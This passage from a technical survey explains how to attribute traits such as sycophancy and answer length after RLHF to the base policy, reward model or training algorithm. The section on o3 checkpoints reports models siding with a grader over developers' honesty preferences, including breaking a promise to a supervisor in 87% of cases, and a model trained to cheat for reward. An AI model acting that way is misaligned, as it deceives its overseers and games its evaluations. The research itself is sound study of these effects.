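Bringing in the reward would get somewhat closer to causes. The following split is an extension that Soubki and colleagues neither propose nor test, but it needs only the samples they already use, plus the reward of each response. For the responses to one prompt, fit a straight line that predicts ω from the reward r:

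ω = a + b·r + e, with b = Cov(ω, r) / Var(r)

The error e is then uncorrelated with the reward, and selection splits into two terms:

Cov(ω, g) = b · Cov(r, g) + Cov(e, g)

The first term is the part of selection linked to reward, and the second is a remainder. For a yes-or-no trait with rate p, Cov(r, g) is p(1−p) times the reward gap, as in the analysis of sycophancy, so the reward-linked part also depends on how common the trait already is.

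Here is the earlier example again, in which flattery rises from 20% to 26%, now with a reward of 0 or 1:

| Response | Before the update | After the update | ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering, reward 1 | 15% | 20% | 1.33 |
| Flattering, reward 0 | 5% | 6% | 1.20 |
| Plain, reward 1 | 35% | 40% | 1.14 |
| Plain, reward 0 | 45% | 34% | 0.76 |

Rewarded responses rise from 50% to 60%, so Cov(ω, r) is 0.10. The variance of the reward is 0.25, so b is 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4. Cov(r, g) is 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, so the reward-linked part is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, or 2 of the 6 points. The other 4 points are the remainder. The table shows that they arise because flattering responses gained more than plain ones with the same reward, and even unrewarded flattering responses became more common.

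The remainder often can't be attributed to the algorithm alone, because it includes increases that the reward caused indirectly. A network rewarded for flattery on some prompts will probably flatter more in general, including in responses that earn no reward. The reward-linked part doesn't measure only the reward model's bias either. A trait can have a positive reward gap only because it accompanies good answers, as with Hahm's keyword.

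When rewards are graded, even a perfect optimiser could leave a remainder. At the KL-regularised optimum, ω grows exponentially with reward, so a straight line fits it badly when updates are large. Rewards of 0 and 1 avoid this problem because a straight line can fit any two points.

The fit also needs several responses to each prompt. Fitting within prompts loses nothing, because ω averages 1 on every prompt and so all selection happens among responses to the same prompt. The hint experiment drew only two responses per question at each step, so the split would need more responses per question.

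A large remainder would mainly be a reason to look further. A developer could rerun the update from the checkpoint before it, using the same rollouts but with shuffled rewards or without clipping, and see how selection changes.

### Comparing checkpoints of o3

Some traits can't be scored from a single response. A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does whatever it thinks will score well, as long as the grader (the automated process that scores responses) rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

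One study measured how far a model follows its grader's preferences over those of its developer's leadership, at several checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The study fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The difference in behaviour between the two copies shows how much the grader's preference influences the model. The study used fine-tuning, although stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, because a capable model might treat such a statement as false or recognise it as a test.

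In one test, the model can complete a coding task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Only the gaps between the two sets of documents are easy to interpret, because at the earlier checkpoint both sets pushed the rate well below its level before the fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest, regardless of what the grader supposedly rewarded.

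Tests of coding style make another explanation less likely, that the later checkpoint is just better at absorbing documents. The documents in these tests gave two authorities opposite preferences on matters such as double quotes. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more when the grader was one of the two authorities. When neither was the grader, the gap between the two authorities stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

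Reward-seeking grew during this run, but the comparison can't show which part of the run caused the increase, because the checkpoints differ in how much training they had and Højmark and colleagues didn't vary the reward, the tasks or the algorithm. The Price equation wouldn't help directly, because the test responses come from fine-tuned copies that were never part of the run.

They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that had already been trained to cheat for reward. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. This suggests that what a run rewards matters, not only how long it lasts.

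If training against reward models also makes a policy act on its beliefs about the grader, a biased reward model could affect the policy in another way. Normally, training can reinforce a trait only after it appears in the rollouts, but such a policy could adopt a trait because of text stating that graders reward it. The o3 experiment shows only part of this, since the documents supplied the beliefs and the tests covered honesty and coding style, not flattery or length.

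The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not replicate the effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so it's hard to say why. As discussed earlier, OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose during its final round of reinforcement learning. A growing tendency to please the grader could have explained that rise, but the null result makes this explanation seem less likely.

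### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) aims to go beyond accounting and identify the pressures that make traits spread. Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes these pressures quantitatively, and report that it held up in tests on different RL pipelines. They want measurements that can settle what have so far been mostly qualitative arguments about training.

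More varied training tasks may make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, supports this hypothesis with a toy model in which reward-seeking could start out rarer and still dominate by the end of training if the training was varied enough.

Suppose a run has 10,000 updates spread evenly over 10 environments. A habit that is rewarded in only one environment is reinforced by 1,000 updates, while a strategy that is rewarded in all of them is reinforced by 10,000. With 1,000 environments, the narrow habit is reinforced by only 10 updates and the general strategy still by 10,000. A narrow habit that is common at the start can still grow faster at first, because behaviors that are sampled more often are reinforced more often, but the more environments there are, the more common it must be at the start to do so.

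The o3 results are compatible with this hypothesis but don't test it, because all the checkpoints came from the same run. A direct test would be to train the same base policy twice, with equal compute but different numbers of environments, and compare how far each model sides with its grader.

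## Comparing the cases: which designs separate which causes

Most of the nine cases change one factor and keep the others fixed, but they change different factors and so rule out different explanations. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira et al.) notes that earlier work often left it unclear whether the reward, the algorithm or an interaction between them caused the amplification. The table shows how well each case separates these possible causes.

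| Case | Varied | Held fixed | Measured | Rival explanation still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with users | N in best-of-N, on prompts with positive or negative reward gaps | Base policy, reward model | Rate of agreement | PPO may add agreement of its own |
| Planted keyword | Base policy, reward model and algorithm, but not in every combination | Preference data in some runs | Share of responses with the keyword | Model size and method differ between combinations |
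| Swapped pretrained models | Pretrained model; in one experiment also the instruction data | Preference data and settings, for the reward models | Scores for single words; cognitive biases | Earlier instruction tuning; architecture |
| Random rewards | Information in the reward; in one experiment the checkpoint and the responses | Base policy and algorithm in the main runs | Accuracy, use of code | Clipping, memorised answers or lucky runs |
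| Longer answers | Preference data, GRPO's loss or DPO's labels | Base policy | Length | Other traits that bring length with them, such as formatting |
| Best-of-N and PPO | Method, strength of optimisation, size of the proxy | Base policy, gold reward model | Gold score at equal KL | Biases that the gold and proxy models share |
| Length penalty | Strength of the penalty | Base policy, reward model, algorithm, β | Length, confidence, accuracy | Pressure to be brief, whatever else the reward model prefers |
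| Goblins and flattery | Nothing by design | Nothing by design | Mentions of creatures; signs of flattery | Any other change in the same training run |
| Hints in arithmetic | How often the hints are right | Base policy, reward rule, questions, algorithm | How often the model follows wrong hints | None obvious, but the model is very small |

### Where the cases agree and differ

The starting model mattered whenever researchers varied it, as in the experiments with the planted keyword, the random rewards and the swapped pretrained models. Changing the reward or the preference labels usually changed the result too. On Stack Exchange questions, Singhal and colleagues made PPO shorten answers instead of lengthening them just by rebalancing the reward model's data.

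There is less evidence about the algorithm, and some of it conflicts. Removing two divisions from GRPO's loss shortened wrong answers. Two teams got nearly opposite results when they removed clipping. The keyword experiment can't rank PPO and DPO, because both drove the keyword rate to 100%. The two methods had also learned similar preferences. Hahm and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward favoured the version with the keyword in 74.4% of matched pairs, against 76.9% for the explicit reward model.

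Several cases show that a trait can grow without being rewarded itself. Soubki and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. They varied how common an unrewarded trait was and how strongly it correlated with quality, then ran 2,000 GRPO updates. The trait rose where the correlation was positive and fell where it was negative, although the reward rule and algorithm stayed the same.

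Tests on fixed responses had mixed success in predicting the outcome of training. Reward gaps on staged responses correctly predicted the direction of change in agreement under best-of-N, while matched pairs predicted the wrong direction for Hahm's keyword. These results may not conflict, because only the first test compared whole responses, including whatever tends to accompany the trait. Both are compatible with the proof in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a fixed test set can mislead.

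None of the nine cases crosses the base policy, the reward model and the algorithm in full. They also differ in how often they repeat a run. Hahm and colleagues ran PPO with two seeds, the length-penalty experiment used four per setting, and Mao and colleagues used 16 per combination. Even three may be too few. When Itzhak and colleagues averaged each model's bias scores over three seeds, the averages correlated with those of the originally released models at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. (Some of the mismatch may come from their cheaper fine-tuning method and, for T5, from using 350,000 of the 15 million original examples.)

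### When two factors interact

Here is an invented experiment with two base policies, two algorithms and one reward model. The table gives the share of flattering responses after training.

| Base policy | Algorithm A | Algorithm B | Difference in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 6% | 14.5% | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| Biased | 60% | 80% | 20 | 2.7 |

A developer switches from training the neutral policy with algorithm A to training the biased policy with algorithm B, and flattery rises by 74 points. How much of the rise is due to the change of algorithm?

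Starting from the old set-up, changing only the algorithm adds 8.5 points and changing only the base policy adds 54. These effects sum to 62.5, leaving 11.5 points of the 74-point rise unexplained. If the developer instead starts from the new set-up and undoes one change at a time, going back to algorithm A removes 20 points and going back to the neutral policy removes 65.5. These sum to 85.5, more than the whole rise. Each comparison is a sound experiment with one factor changed, but the estimates differ because the algorithm's effect in percentage points depends on the base policy. A comparison that keeps the base policy fixed can't reveal that dependence.

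The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each change's contribution over the possible orders of the changes. The algorithm contributes 8.5 points if it changes first and 20 if it changes second. The average is 14.25 points for the algorithm and 59.75 for the base policy, and these do add up to 74.

Even when the contributions add up to the total, how the total is divided depends on the scale. Algorithm B has a larger effect on the biased policy when measured in percentage points (20 against 8.5). It has a larger effect on the neutral policy when measured as a ratio of rates, because it multiplies the rate of flattery by 2.4 there and by 1.3 in the biased policy. It multiplies the odds by the same factor in both, so on that scale there is no interaction to divide. The algorithm's share of the total is 19% in percentage points and 24% in log-odds.

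The division also depends on the reference point. Suppose the developer's old base policy had been only somewhat less biased than the new one, ending at 30% under A and 53% under B. The odds ratio between the algorithms would still be 2.7, but the total rise would be 50 points, and the Shapley value would assign about 22 of them, or 43%, to the algorithm. The algorithm's share would more than double, although neither the algorithms nor the biased policy had changed.

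Shares of variance have the same weakness. Christian and colleagues cite their earlier finding that the choice of language model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently ten reward models ranked words. That figure describes those ten models, and a sample with more varied preference data would probably have given a lower one.

In the random-reward experiments, Mao and colleagues crossed two checkpoints with two sets of responses, and the mean gain in accuracy ranged from 0.6 to 13.7 points. By the Shapley value, the checkpoint accounts for about 7.4 of the 13.1 points between those extremes and the responses for about 5.8. But which factor appears to matter more depends on one lucky run out of 64, which gained 66.5 points. Without that run, the checkpoint accounts for 5.3 points and the responses for 7.8.

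### Comparing checkpoints before and after a stage

Developers of open models often publish a checkpoint from the end of each training stage, so it is easy to measure how much a trait changes during a stage. That change can differ from the stage's causal effect on the final rate. Suppose agreement with users rises from 10% to 40% during SFT and then to 45% during reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning alone would have taken the pretrained model from 10% to 40%, skipping SFT would have lowered the final rate by only 5 points, even though the rate rose by 30 points during SFT.

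The last stage is an exception because no stage follows it. Skipping it would leave exactly the "before" model, so the 5-point difference is its effect in that run. But this is the combined effect of the reward, the algorithm, the prompts, the sampling settings and one random seed. It might be different with another base policy.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained their own sequence of checkpoints instead of using released ones. They fine-tuned three Pythia models and Llama-7B on the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, then trained each resulting SFT model separately with PPO and with DPO. They tested five properties at each checkpoint.

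| Property | Pretrained model to final model, on average | Where most of the change happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with stereotypes (0 to 1) | Below 0.4 to above 0.8 | SFT |
| Accuracy on questions that invite false beliefs | 25% lower | SFT |
| Leaking private information | 12% higher | PPO and DPO |
| Failing to recognise a wrong action | 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | Both stages |
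| Toxicity | No clear change | Slight rise in SFT, then a fall |

The toxicity result shows how one dataset can push a trait in opposite directions depending on the training method, so neither the data nor the SFT stage alone explains it. By an automatic rating, 5.7% of the chosen responses were highly toxic, against 8.6% of the rejected ones. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to SFT imitating the chosen responses, including the toxic ones, while PPO and DPO learn from the contrast with the rejected responses, which were more often toxic.

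PPO and DPO mostly changed these properties in the same direction, so the causes probably lie in the preference data and SFT model that the two runs shared. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because PPO used a public reward model built on GPT-J-6B, while DPO learned directly from the preference pairs.

Two of the five results may reflect a single trait, a tendency to say yes. In the stereotype test, the model reads a biased statement and gets a worse score if it agrees. In the ethics test, the model reads about a wrong action and gets a better score if it answers yes when asked whether the action is against human morality. A model that learned to say yes more often would therefore look both more prejudiced and more ethical. Li and colleagues suggest that sycophancy explains the stereotype result, but the same tendency could explain some of the improvement in ethics.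 Adding acceptable actions to the ethics test, where the right answer is no, would help show whether it does.

The choice of test cases can also bias a comparison across stages in favour of one stage. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo 3 through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, studying failures to follow instructions, such as using a comma after the user had forbidden commas. For each failure, they found the token where the answer went wrong and an alternative that would have corrected it. They tracked the difference between the two tokens' logits, the scores from which a model calculates probabilities. A difference of 1 means the model favours the wrong token by odds of 2.7 to 1.

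SFT produced the largest changes in how the model weighted the parts of the prompt, DPO continued in the same direction, and reinforcement learning added little. Tan and colleagues caution that SFT targets instruction-following more directly and came first, so it may have left few failures for the later stages to correct.

Their selection of cases adds to this advantage. They chose failures at step 1,000 of SFT where the model clearly preferred the wrong token. Some of these preferences were probably quirks of that checkpoint and would tend to fade by the next one regardless of the training. This regression to the mean could account for part of the early drop. Choosing failures at the end of SFT would give DPO and reinforcement learning a fairer test. The measure also fixes the beginning of each answer, even though later checkpoints might never write that beginning.

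### Estimating the effect of a skipped stage

The direct way to find the effect of an early stage is to train again without it, but for a large model this is often too expensive. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, estimate the result from records of the original run. They use the potential-outcomes framework from statistics, which defines an effect as the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the treatment. Here the treatment is a stage S, a set of weight updates. If θ_K are the final weights and γ(x, θ) measures the model's behaviour on an input x, the effect of the stage is

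τ_S = γ(x, θ_K) − γ(x, θ_K without S)

The second term imagines a run that skips the updates in S and carries out all the others.

To estimate it, they begin with a single update t. Right after that update, the real run and the imagined one differ by exactly the change it made to the weights, w = θ_{t+1} − θ_t. Each later update alters this difference slightly, because the two runs now compute their gradients at different weights. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η_k, the difference after update k is approximately

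w_{k+1} = (I − η_k·H_k) · w_k

where I is the identity matrix and H_k is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes when the weights do. At the end of training, multiplying w by the gradient of γ gives the estimated effect of update t, and adding up these estimates over the stage gives the stage's score. The full method also tracks momentum and weight decay.

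The approximation works only while the two runs stay close. Zhang and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with the square of the size of the stage's updates, and exponentially with the learning rate and the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training. The method is therefore most reliable for late stages, and for pretraining the bound is likely too loose to be useful. The last stage doesn't need the method, because the checkpoint from before that stage is already the model that skipping it would produce.

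The scores were tested by retraining models without one of three stages. For a language model that detects toxic comments, the estimated and real effects correlated at 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97 for the three stages in order. On photographs of faces, the correlations were 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84, which fits the prediction that early stages are harder to estimate. On chest X-rays, they were 0.93, 0.98 and 0.74, which does not fit it. A high correlation means that the method identified which test examples a stage helped most, but the estimated effects could still all be too large or too small.

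Another test divided training into ten stages and scored each on how much it taught a model to rely on a misleading cue, such as gender when the task was to recognise blond hair. Retraining without the two highest-scoring stages weakened the reliance on gender, and retraining without the lowest-scoring stage strengthened it.

All of these are classification tasks, and reinforcement learning poses a further problem because it breaks the estimator's assumption that later updates use the same data in both runs. The policy generates its own training data, so a run without SFT would produce different responses for the reward model to score. The estimate would omit this effect, although it is one of the main ways a base policy influences the result.

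The score also covers a whole stage, so for a reinforcement-learning stage it would not show whether the reward model or the algorithm was responsible. Scoring individual updates might help if the cause were confined to a few of them, but a biased reward model affects nearly every batch. In a test with deliberately corrupted images, Zhang and colleagues found that the method was worse at identifying the affected batches when the corruption was spread evenly over all of them.

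### Tracing a change to training examples

Li and colleagues also tried to find out which examples caused the changes they measured. They used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(train)

Here L is the loss and H⁻¹ is the inverse of its Hessian. Computing this inverse is impractical for a language model, so they used an approximation called DataInf. Their test pairs were responses from before and after a stage, so an example scored highly if it pushed the model in the direction of the observed change.

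The scores for SFT and DPO were computed on the language model. PPO doesn't train the policy on the preference pairs, so its scores were computed on the reward model instead. The PPO scores therefore indicate which pairs led the reward model to favour the new responses, but they don't measure anything that PPO itself added.

The average scores for the two largest models ranged from −0.018 to 0.124 on a scale from −1 to 1. Li and colleagues divided each set of scores by its largest member, so the averages can't be read as shares, and averages for different stages are not on a common scale. A low average may only mean that a few examples had very large scores. The mathematics also relies on assumptions that large networks don't meet. Li and colleagues defend it by saying that their loss functions are convex, but they are convex in the model's outputs, not in its weights. They compared the scores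 with the benchmark trends and with human judgement of selected examples, but retraining without the highest-scoring examples would be a stronger test.

Influence scores could still be useful in a case like OLMo 3's DPO data, where sycophancy rose even though the pairs showed no preference for agreement. Reading the pairs can only reveal biases visible in the text. Influence scores depend on how each example changes the weights, so in principle they could find examples that contribute to sycophancy but look harmless.

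### A protocol in order of cost

The cheapest checks need no training, and they may settle the question before the expensive ones begin.

1. **Measure the trait in the base policy.** Sample, say, 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, with the same prompt format and sampling settings as in training. Keep the rate for each prompt, not only the average.

2. **Measure the reward gap on those samples.** Score all 8,000 responses and compare those with and without the trait on the same prompt. Then weight each response by exp(r/β) to estimate the trait's rate at the KL-regularised optimum. Suppose the base rate is 20%, this estimate is 35% and the trained policy is at 50%. The base policy and the reward model are then enough to explain a rise to 35%, and the other 15 points need another explanation. Add matched pairs to check whether the trait itself is rewarded.

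3. **Run best-of-N.** The scored samples already contain the results for every N up to 16. If the trained policy shows clearly more of the trait than best-of-N does at the same mean reward, look at the training method next.

4. **Train on a random or neutral reward.** Shuffle the reward model's scores among the responses to each prompt, and look at the average change over several seeds. A flat result doesn't clear the algorithm, so follow up with a reward that is informative but unrelated to the trait, such as a check of the final answer.

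5. **Change the loss.** Replace one component, for example GRPO's division by length, and keep the reward model and base policy. Compare the runs at equal KL and at equal reward, as well as after equal numbers of steps.

6. **Change the sampler.** Vary the rollout temperature or the group size during training, one at a time, and evaluate every resulting policy with the same settings.

7. **Cross the factors that still look important.** Two base policies and two reward models make four combinations, or 16 runs with four seeds each. Adding a second algorithm doubles that. Rescale the reward models so that their scores have a similar spread on the base policies' responses.

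*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing even a single correction to a reward model on at least two base policies. It also recommends reporting length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, in case the correction has shifted the problem to another trait.

Measuring an interaction as precisely as an average effect takes four times as many runs. If repeated runs of one combination have a standard deviation of s points, and each of the four combinations has n seeds, the standard error is s/√n for the average effect of either factor and 2s/√n for the interaction. With s = 5 and four seeds, these errors are 2.5 and 5 points. The 11.5-point interaction in the invented example would then be only a little more than two standard errors from zero.

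Developers should choose the scale before they see the results and publish the rate for every combination and seed. Readers who prefer odds to percentage points, or who start from a different base policy, can then divide the effect among the causes themselves.
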